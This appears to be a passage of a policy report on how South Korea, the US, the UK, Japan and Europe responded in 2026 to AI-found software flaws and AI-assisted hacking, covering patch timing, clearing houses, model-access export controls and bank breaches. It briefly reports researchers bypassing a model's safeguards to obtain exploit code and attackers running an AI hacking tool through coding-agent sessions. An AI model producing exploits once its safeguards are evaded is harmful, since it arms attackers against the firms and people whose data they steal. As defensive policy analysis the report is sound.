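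| Japan, 18 May | Operators of critical infrastructure | Prepare for more patches at a faster rate | Use it actively | Use AI to detect and respond to attacks | Planning for a flood of patches, active use of AI |

Of the four, only the British letter leads to a patch deadline in days. The deadline is 14 days, but readers have to look it up in the Cyber Essentials requirements, and officials set it before Mythos. "Without delay" sounds stricter but is easier to ignore, because a manager who waits for the next monthly maintenance date can argue that the delay was unavoidable.

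The advice about AI differs partly because it was written for different audiences. A power company has engineers who can run AI tools, while a shop with no IT staff benefits more from turning on multi-factor login. But the British letter also went to banks, supermarkets and manufacturers with large security teams. The ministers gave them no advice about AI, though they could easily have added a separate page for large companies.

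### Old advice without money or deadlines

Such letters are usually criticised for telling firms what they already know and giving them neither money nor a deadline. The British ministers accepted the first criticism but argued that the old measures remain the right ones because most successful attacks still use simple, known weaknesses. The evidence available at the time supports them, since both the February campaign that GAO described and AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed what AI could do against weak defences. The old advice was therefore more useful to a firm without basic controls than it had been a year earlier.

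Several Korean specialists thought the old measures were no longer enough. Financial News' *AI Hacks AI* (2026) reported experts' view that strict access rights and manual patching would not stop attacks by capable AI. It cited a report by Naver Cloud, a cloud provider with an interest in selling newer kinds of protection. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told Asia Business Daily that only AI could respond to an attack by Mythos. Nobody had tested this claim, because AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders. The narrower point about manual patching is stronger. Installing updates is still the right measure, but doing it by hand once a fortnight gives an attacker with AI plenty of time.

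A more serious objection is that many firms cannot act on advice. In MSIT's survey for 2025, which Segye Ilbo cited in October, only 35.3% of companies had a security unit. Firms with 10 to 249 workers had an average of 1.3 people responsible for security, compared with 4.4 at larger firms. The newspaper also reported critics' complaint that official warnings often led to no action, because small firms struggled to find the affected machines and patch them without stopping work. The security company SK Shieldus examined breaches at small and mid-sized companies between 2021 and 2025 and found that an average of 106 days passed between the first intrusion and the start of an investigation. A warning letter would not shorten that delay much, though SK Shieldus sells monitoring and its cases may be worse than average.

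Money is a large part of the problem. In the same MSIT survey, the difficulty companies named most often was finding a security budget (49.1%), while 23.0% had trouble hiring specialists, according to Kwak. A deadline alone would not solve this. A firm with one overworked IT employee might meet it by neglecting other work, such as checking its backups.

The Korean notice also missed many of the firms most in need of help. It went to CISOs at 30,000 companies, a tiny fraction of the country's businesses, and could not reach firms without a CISO. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for 6,991 of the 8,565 incidents that companies reported between 2021 and June 2026, or 81.6%, according to figures from a lawmaker's office published in Segye Ilbo. Such firms make up nearly all Korean businesses, so the figure does not show that each one runs a higher risk than a large company. The British letter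 was open to everyone, but owners had to notice it and act on it, which many had not done with earlier guidance.

Korean lawmakers pressed the government on money and timing at the hearing of 28 April. Lee Ju-hee, of the governing Democratic Party, called for a national strategy with its own budget, staff and organisations. Others objected that the government's plan for developing security technology would start only after 2027. Ryu replied that MSIT was already alerting CISOs, that consulting for small firms and written guidelines should come at the same time, and that funding to strengthen security more generally belonged in the next year's budget, Asia Business Daily reported. Most of the money would therefore not be available until January 2027. If the growth rate AISI estimated in February held, the length of hacking tasks that a model could reliably complete would more than triple between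 the hearing and January.

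## May to July 2026: national systems for sharing and fixing software flaws

By late May 2026 AI was finding software flaws faster than people could fix them, a problem that letters to company boards could not help with. On 22 May Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix the flaws Project Glasswing had found. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

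A week later South Korea announced a national centre that would collect information on flaws and patches and send it to companies. In July the United States opened a clearing house called Gold Eagle to sort the growing number of flaw reports. Both governments wanted organisations to hear sooner what to do about newly discovered flaws.

### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a free encryption component used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that browsers rely on to check that a website really belongs to a bank or an email provider. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

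When an AI model reports a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. Anthropic mostly leaves this to six outside security firms. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 possible open-source flaws that the model had rated serious. Maintainers did not yet know about most of the rest.

The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers in private. If a flaw affects many products, a coordinator can contact all their makers. In the US, the coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes reports through a platform called VINCE. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* uses the same platform. Reports can stall here too, because many maintainers are volunteers who also receive many worthless AI-written reports. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to maintainers by 2 November. The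 maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them.

Next the maintainers write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A public notice usually follows, with an entry in CVE, the worldwide list of known flaws. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Some maintainers release a fix without any notice, and their users may never learn that the update was urgent.

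The long wait before publication assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, which is becoming a less safe assumption. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. He expects more such cases as unreported findings get older. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers can too.

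The last step is installation, which each user must decide on separately. Fixes to a component such as wolfSSL take longer to reach users, because the maker of a router or payment terminal must first build the new version into its own update. The device's owner may not know that it contains wolfSSL.

### Thirteen days or none

Suppose a software maker publishes a flaw and its patch on the same day, and attackers have a usable exploit one day later. A firm that installs the patch after 14 days, the Cyber Essentials limit, is exposed for 13 days. A firm that takes three days is exposed for two, and one that takes one day closes the flaw just in time.

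One day may be an overestimate. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), hackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes. The article also cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. The table also includes both cases.

| Firm installs the patch after | Exposure if the exploit comes one day after the patch | If it comes within minutes | If it comes seven days before the patch |
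|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 3 days | 2 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | none | 1 day | 8 days |

In the last column, even the fastest firm is exposed for a week before it has a fix to install. During that week it depends on other protections, such as limited access rights and monitoring.

The number of patches matters as much as the delay. If a hospital gets 20 patches a month and installs each one after 14 days, and attackers can exploit each flaw after one day, it has about nine exploitable flaws open at any time. At 80 patches a month, it has about 35. Cutting the delay to three days would reduce that to about five, but the hospital would need staff or automated tools to keep up. Real numbers should be lower because attackers never exploit most flaws.

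### South Korea's plan of 29 May

South Korea's science ministry presented its plan for private companies at a ministers' meeting on 29 May, after the government had already tried out part of it. *Government launches public private response system for hacker grade AI cyber threats* (Lee) reports that officials had analysed 88 published flaws, identified two that affected South Korea, and sent out a warning about those two on 24 May. Anthropic's dashboard had listed the same number of flaws with public identifiers two days earlier, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), so officials had probably worked through that list. This sorting is useful because a security chief is more likely to act on two relevant warnings than on 88.

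The National Security Office in the presidential office leads the new system. It makes sure news of flaws, patches and attacks moves quickly between the public, private and military sectors, and it coordinates the response to serious incidents. Under it, MSIT runs a central situation room for the private sector, and each ministry runs one for the industries it oversees.

A new Vulnerability Management Centre at KISA is responsible for the technical work. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026), the centre gathers flaws and patches from public notices, private reports and other agencies in KISA's online vulnerability portal (KNVD). Its staff analyse them and send recommended actions to the CISOs of about 28,000 companies, the situation rooms, and existing networks through which companies share information about threats.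 MSIT also planned to test frontier models in this work once it had access to them.

The government treats companies differently according to how much damage a break-in could do:

- About 1,200 major companies and institutions must keep track of their equipment, look for flaws and install patches themselves, and the responsible ministry inspects whether they have done so. They include operators of critical communications systems, companies that must hold the state's security-management certificate, large firms in finance, healthcare and energy, the biggest hospitals and major private universities.
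- SMEs get an online tool that assesses their security, and AI-assisted checks of the software they sell. They also get technical help with software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components inside a piece of software.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. A company that has one for each of its products can search them for "wolfSSL" on the day a flaw becomes public, instead of asking every supplier. An SBOM shows only where the component is, and the company needs a new one whenever the software changes.

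Officials also said they would monitor about 350 million internet domains a day to catch malicious sites as soon as they appear, according to SBS. If officials suspect an incident involving an AI service, a review committee will meet at once to start an investigation.

The inspections are the strongest part of the plan because somebody will check whether companies have acted. But they cover only about 1,200 organisations, equal to about 4% of the CISO mailing list. The other companies on the list get only a recommendation.

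South Korea was also weak at the first step in the process, finding and reporting flaws. In February the National AI Strategy Committee had proposed a formal system for doing this, along with legal changes to let well-meaning hackers look for flaws without breaking the law. Yoon Doo-sik, who sits on the committee's security task force and runs a technology company, told a conference in April that the US and the EU already had such systems. ZDNet Korea (2026) quoted Yoon as saying South Korea was not set up to patch zero-days properly. The centre can pass on what others have published, but it will hear about fewer flaws in Korean software while researchers risk prosecution for looking.

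### Gold Eagle in the United States

President Trump ordered the creation of the American clearing house, Gold Eagle, on 2 June. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July and said it was already collecting and ranking software flaws. The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Department of War. Placing it there makes some sense, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

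A senior official told reporters that participants coordinate their scanning so that they don't search the same software twice (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The official said engineers from government and industry then confirm that the flaws are real, decide which matter most and help to fix them. In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software for the first stage. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for each report that qualifies.

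Removing duplicates should save maintainers a lot of work. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger as duplicates by November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Several companies scanning the same programs with similar models are likely to produce many more duplicates.

Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix software flaws. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the initiative day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted.

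The specialists whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month later were sceptical. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, saw no need for a government scheme, since private companies were doing the job well. Stamos works for one of them, and several others, including IBM and the Linux Foundation, have started rival projects. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on the reporting of flaws, said the CERT Coordination Center does not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could sit in VINCE for weeks or months. If that happens, Gold Eagle will have added another delay. Moussouris also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

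Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers, but sees an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials, unlike volunteer software maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. They can also suggest other protections to a power company that cannot patch its control equipment.

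Companies also worried about their legal protection. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information with Gold Eagle, but it was due to expire on 30 September. The official quoted in The Record said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let it expire.

America's Gold Eagle mainly handles the work before a patch exists, which is sorting reports of flaws and getting them to the right software maker. KISA's centre in Korea concentrates on the work after publication, when companies need to learn that a patch exists and that it matters to them. A country needs both kinds of work, though smaller countries can rely on the American sorting as long as makers release their patches to everybody at once.

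### Japan and Europe

Japan put together a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield instead of a new clearing house. The name refers to a sacred mirror, because officials want to see the threat accurately. A health ministry (MHLW) briefing lists nine measures. Several concern the software, such as warnings to software makers, closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies, and technical help from Japan's AI safety institute. Others concern users, including alerts to infrastructure operators and early action in finance that other industries can copy.

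The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has run a public European database of software flaws since 2025. Like CVE, it lists known flaws, but it does not help software makers check large numbers of AI-generated reports.

On 15 July, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance for software makers, as Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports. The agencies advised makers to set up clear procedures for receiving reports from outside researchers and fixing the flaws they find. A clearing house depends on such procedures because it can pass on a report only if the software maker is ready to receive it.

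### Counting flaws found, fixed and exploited

The size of the backlog depends heavily on what one counts.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 16,000 | 22 May | Flaws rated serious in Glasswing's first report: over 10,000 in partners' software and 6,202 in open-source software |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Everything Anthropic's models flagged as a possible flaw in open-source software, before any check |
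| 5,087 | 2 November | Findings that Anthropic or its security firms had reported to maintainers |
| 629 | 2 November | Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed, by Anthropic's dashboard |
| 217 | 2 November | Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger |
| 4,866 | 2 November | Further flaws in the ledger, reported but not marked as fixed |
| Over 100,000 | Mid-November | Flaws publicly recorded worldwide in 2026, whoever found them |
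| About 1.4% | Mid-November | Share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit |

The figure of 16,000, which South Korea's government used to justify its plan, is probably too high because its open-source part relies on the model's own ratings. People checked 1,752 of those open-source flaws and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws would be serious.

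VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the most quoted comparison, between the 217 flaws marked as fixed and the 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported. It also counts only 15 new fixes since September. The ledger understates progress. Its two figures add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the 4,866 probably include about 400 flaws that maintainers had already fixed. On the dashboard, fixes rose from 421 in September to 629 in November, so VulnCheck's charge that fixing had stalled looks wrong.

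Maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, when the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Over the same period the number of reports without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Some of those reports will never lead to a fix because there is nothing to repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He found that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Anthropic says 94.2% of the checked findings are real flaws, but according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Those reports also take up maintainers' limited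 time.

The French technology site Clubic reported in November that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck could trace only 442 flaws directly to Anthropic, and only two of those were known to have been exploited.

Only about 1.4% of flaws are known to be exploited, so a firm that could pick out the right ones would have far fewer urgent patches to install. But according to Clubic, that share has stayed about the same while the total number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too, to around 1,400. These figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In August, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization", as the law firm Wiley noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Ranking flaws this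 way is sensible, but few companies can do it well alone, which is a good argument for central analysis.

### Why an alert does not install a patch

When KISA sends an alert, each company still has to install the fix itself, which is slow. The government can analyse a flaw once for everybody, but it does not know what software runs on a particular hospital's servers and has no authority to restart them.

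KISA's experience shows that many people ignore a warning even when the fix is easy. In 2026, KISA and four antivirus makers ran a service that warned computer users about outdated, vulnerable programs. Users could remove or update a program by pressing a button, without installing anything new. The Korean news site OhmyNews reported that the service flagged 12.31 million vulnerable programs over eight months and that users dealt with 5.55 million of them, or 45%. Some people may have received the same warning several times, so the share who eventually acted could be higher.

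Companies have stronger reasons than home users to fix software flaws, and they usually have someone whose job it is. But updates can also disrupt more at a company, as the banks' fear of outages showed, and no antivirus program can update a payment system at the click of a button.

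## June to July 2026: access to restricted AI models and plans for domestic ones

An alert covers only flaws that somebody has already found and reported. Researchers abroad search Linux and Windows for flaws, but they have little reason to search a Korean bank's own payment system, and usually can't see its code. The bank must search that system itself, ideally with a model at least as good as the attacker's. In spring 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided who could use the strongest models for this work, and in June the US government took over some of those decisions. South Korea confirmed on 3 June that it had access to Anthropic's Mythos. On 12 June the US government blocked foreigners from using the newest version, and in July the South Korean government promised a security model of its own.

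### Who got access first

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. If so, a bank that got access in June had at least six months to search its software for vulnerabilities before attackers could do the same, while one that had to wait until December might have no head start.

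In mid-May the UK's AISI was still the only institution outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to DigitalToday. On 11 May Ryu Je-myeong of MSIT met Anthropic's head of policy, and the ministry asked the company to share information about flaws. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reported that the ministry was also considering joining Project Glasswing. At the end of May, Financial News reported that South Korea's efforts to join had run into difficulties because the project was closed and centred on the US.

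OpenAI was the first company to give South Korea access, announcing in late May that South Korea and Japan would join the US and Canada in its access programme for governments. Members get the company's latest security models as they are released, mainly to find and patch flaws, and pay according to use. DigitalToday reported that KISA would handle the practical work, though each Korean institution still had to pass an approval process.

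On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in addition to the original 50 or so. MSIT confirmed the next day that KISA had joined. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* also cites a report that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were among the new members. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is sensible while access is limited, but small firms benefit only through their suppliers.

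### The American order of 2 June

President Trump's order of the same day, which created the Gold Eagle clearing house, also gave the US government a part in deciding who gets new models. Under the voluntary arrangement set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

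The order directs officials to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. It makes no similar provision for allied governments. It also states that nothing in this arrangement authorises a compulsory licence for new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop a release.

### Eighteen days of export controls

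Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

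There are two accounts of the reason for the order. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a different account, reported by the Washington Post. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic then told them it had given access to about 50 more, and took several days to name them. The additions reportedly included an unnamed South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Both accounts may be true, but the second is more worrying for foreign governments, because better safeguards in the model would not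 settle a dispute about which foreigners to trust.

The export controls had little practical effect on South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that they halted the country's part in Project Glasswing, but that Korean companies had not yet begun to use the model actively. It is unclear why all of their work had to stop, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Those should have included Mythos Preview, the older version that KISA expected to receive.

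American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, with government approval on 26 June. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced the next day that it had restored both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also tightened Fable 5's filters, which then blocked harmless coding requests more often.

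Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch". Japan's government had started talking more to OpenAI and Google, but these companies are also American, so using them gives limited protection against a US government decision. At the US government's request, OpenAI had by then restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Its promise to give allied governments the latest models therefore also depends on US policy.

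### South Korea's domestic security model

On 16 July South Korean President Lee Jae-myung told ministers to prepare as if access to restricted AI models would end. OhmyNews reported that he compared the country's position to relying on a neighbour to guard the front gate, when the neighbour might take offence, throw it open and leave. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon admitted that South Korea's existing models were not good enough to deal with the threat and proposed two remedies.

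The quicker remedy was to train an existing Korean model further on security data. At a press conference marking the minister's first year in office, Bae said this model would reach the public sector before the end of 2026, and that the government would consider offering it to private firms late that year or early in 2027. The slower remedy was to build a Korean frontier model comparable to Mythos. Bae estimated that this would take about 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, at a hardware cost of about 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion), according to The Korea Times.

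That works out at 350 million won per processor, excluding electricity, staff and data. The state was giving each developer in its existing programme at most about 750 processors of an older type. Bae was trying to persuade the finance authorities to pay, so the estimate was partly an argument for more money. The government had not decided whether to provide it. In October the Electronic Times reported that ministries were discussing a frontier project for 2027 that would aim to overtake the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba, a lower target than matching the best American models.

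The timetable for the quicker model soon slipped. MSIT invited bids on 22 July and on 3 September chose a group led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom. According to the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, it promised the winner 256 Nvidia B200 processors for ten months, with a review after five. Segye Ilbo reports that an interim model is due in February 2027 and the final report in July 2027. An executive at LG CNS, which helps run the project, told Seo Hyo-bin (2026), a reporter for iNews24, that the group hoped to give a demonstration by the end of 2026. The public sector will therefore probably see a demonstration in December rather than the working model Bae had promised.

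The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the group is building two models. Naver's will specialise in defence and LG's in attack. In training, LG's model looks for flaws and ways in, Naver's tries to detect and block it, and each learns from the other's successes. The group has about 830 terabytes of security data, including records of malicious software. It also wants to train the models on the steps human experts took to solve real cases, information that is hard to find on the internet.

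Jang Yu-mi (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea that Naver plans to train its model from scratch on 4,000 of its own processors. Training from scratch takes far more computing than the further training Bae described in July, and may explain part of the delay.

### AI inside banks' separate networks

Even with access to an American model, a South Korean bank cannot use it to search internal code unless that code can leave the bank's separate network. The Financial Services Commission gave the large companies that passed its assessment a one-year exemption that allows this.

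The regulator may not renew the banks' exemption, and Washington may withdraw the model. A model that runs on a bank's own computers avoids both risks, and LG CNS plans smaller versions of the Korean models for closed networks. Bizhankook's *The Era of AI-driven Hacking* reports that Woori Financial Group has bought an AI tool that attacks the group's services from outside, as a hacker would, and that KB Financial Group is developing its own testing agents. Testing from outside does not require access to internal systems, so it probably does not need the exemption, but it may miss flaws that an intruder could use once inside.

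### Whether to build, borrow or download

South Korea can seek access to restricted American models, develop its own, or run an open-weight model that someone else has trained. The table compares these options.

| Option | Risk of losing it | Main cost | Available | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted American model | Washington can cut it off within hours | Fees, by use at OpenAI | Since June 2026, with interruptions | The strongest |
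| Open-weight model on Korean computers | None for the downloaded version, but the maker may stop releasing new ones | Computers and staff to run it | Now | Four to seven months behind in hacking, by AISI's July estimate |
| Naver and LG security models | No foreign control over the finished model | 256 state processors, over 4,000 from the companies | Interim version February 2027, final report July 2027 | LG aims for at least 80% of an open model's score |
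| Korean frontier model | No foreign control over the finished model | About 3.5 trillion won for hardware | No firm date | Aim not settled |

The case for a domestic model is strongest if the government treats it as a backup. Wang Yun-jong, a professor at Dongduk Women's University, told Bizhankook that the American controls had made the "switch-off risk" real, and that Korea should have its own model for such an emergency instead of one meant to compete in the market. Korean security companies have further reason to want one because they compete with foreign rivals that get early access to the best models, and because some of their customers will not send sensitive data abroad, as Park Jin-hyung (2026) reported in the Electronic Times. But domestic models would still depend on American exports, since both the security models and the proposed frontier model need Nvidia's processors. New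 controls could stop further deliveries, but not the use of processors already in the country.

The main objection is that the domestic models may be too weak to be a useful backup. LG wants its attacking model to score at least 80% as high as GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, on the CyberGym benchmark. By July 2027, attackers will have been able to download GLM 5.3 for at least ten months. LG CNS says it aims to match global models fully, so members of the group have stated different goals.

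Naver argues that a smaller model can catch up by giving up some general science and mathematics to concentrate on security. This may work for routine jobs such as sorting alerts, but it looks less promising for finding new flaws, because Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking skill to its general ability in coding and reasoning. Bae made a similar point in July, noting that Mythos was not designed only for security.

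Kim Seung-joo of Korea University told the Electronic Times that the government should decide whether it wanted to use Korean models or have a world-class security model. If it wanted the second, Kim said, it should not restrict developers to particular domestic models. This is good advice, because a downloaded open model, trained further on the group's Korean security data, would give the country a backup sooner and probably a stronger one. Some ministries may refuse to run a Chinese model on sensitive systems, and a weaker Korean one could still be worth having for them. For everyday searches, paying for American access makes more sense than waiting, provided the work can move to another model at short notice.

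### What a firm without security staff gains

These models do little by themselves for a firm that has no staff to use them. In October researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. One of the teams, Calif, had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's developers released updates, and KISA issued a warning at about 11 p.m. on 21 October. By the next day code for exploiting the flaws was public. The Korea Times' *PHP security flaws alarm Korean government, companies* (2026) reports that experts were most worried about small firms that run websites without security staff. Those firms could benefit from the American model through a free update, but they still needed somebody to install it.

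Prime Minister Han Seong-sook acknowledged in July that government help with security for very small firms was limited, and proposed regular checks to inform them of security flaws. The Naver group has promised a service that checks small firms for flaws and attacks, and plans to release its models for free commercial use, according to Segye Ilbo. A web-hosting company could make better use of such a model than most of its customers, because it can update or shield thousands of small websites at once without waiting for each owner to read a warning.

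## September to December 2026: the attacks that tested the preparations

Hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks three weeks before the PHP emergency, in the first serious test of governments' preparations. Japan recorded a surge in break-ins the same month, and attackers raised the temperature of supermarket freezers in France and then across Europe. In late November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that standard protections could have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Officials had recommended most of these protections in the spring, but many organisations still lacked them.

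The evidence that attackers used AI is much better for some of these cases than for others.

| Case | How attackers got in, or tried to | Evidence that they used AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms, from 30 September | Poorly protected systems for staff, contractors and loan agents | Strong for part of the campaign: traces of an AI hacking tool |
| Japan, 1 to 16 October | Unauthorised access of any kind | Suspected in many cases |
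| Refrigeration systems, October and November | Old controllers open to the internet, with weak passwords | None found |
| PHP websites, from 17 October | Two flaws that AI had helped defenders find | Likely for some attempts, but unproven |

### South Korean banks and lenders

The breach at Shinhan Bank came to light on 30 September. Seven financial firms had reported leaks by 4 October, and the total reached 16 by 14 October. The 16 included four banks, four savings banks, consumer lenders and cryptocurrency businesses. According to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026), the attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but regulators found no sign of stolen account or card numbers. In late October the attacks spread to brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges and caused the first reported loss of assets.

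In the first wave, the attackers avoided the banks' core systems and got into a service for loan brokers at Shinhan, a mobile work system for staff at KB Kookmin and a sales support system at Hana. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that they probably also tried passwords stolen from other websites. The three banks had together spent nearly 124 billion won on information security the year before.

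Investigators found traces of Artex on a server that the attackers had probably used. Artex is an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. It uses AI to look for a way in and chooses each step based on what the last one revealed. On 4 October the chairman of the FSC, the financial regulator, said only that AI could not be ruled out. Four days later, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had used Artex with the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

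None of these was a restricted model like Mythos. GLM-5.3 is the open model that LG measures its own attacking model against. Keeping the strongest models away from criminals would not have stopped this campaign, though it is still worthwhile.

CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money. In mid-October, regulators were still investigating whether one group was behind all 16 breaches. They may never find out, as the attackers remain unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial firms since 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

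The banks were slow to notice the break-ins. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that Shinhan took more than 15 hours to detect the intrusion, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68. In AISI's December test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took over an entire simulated network in about the time Shinhan took. Yet Shinhan, the fastest of the three banks, lost data on 25,727 customers, while KB Kookmin lost data on 119 and Hana on 89. The losses evidently depended more on how much an outside system could reach than on a day's difference in detection time.

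The regulator reacted within days. On 2 October the FSC told firms to identify every system that outsiders could easily reach, look for routes to internal data that required no login, and share the attackers' internet addresses with KISA and other agencies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. On 4 October it ordered firms to block outside access to systems unless the business depended on it. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, also alerted about 500 of them to the attackers' addresses and gave them until 8 October to report on their own checks.

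The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that the same address had appeared at all seven of the first victims, so sharing the addresses was sensible. But an attacker can change address in minutes. Closing systems that nobody outside the firm needs to reach protects for longer, and firms could have done it in April.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

In Japan, the rise in breaches appears to have extended well beyond banking. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate, the total for October would have been about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly level in the spring.

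The number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. When hackers break into a company that stores data for hundreds of others, each customer may file its own report. News of the South Korean breaches may also have led companies to look for intruders they would otherwise have missed. The PHP flaws do not explain the rise, because they became public only on 20 October.

Many of the Japanese cases are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from ordinary break-ins. The May notice was for operators of critical infrastructure, so most Japanese companies were not among its intended readers.

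### The PHP emergency

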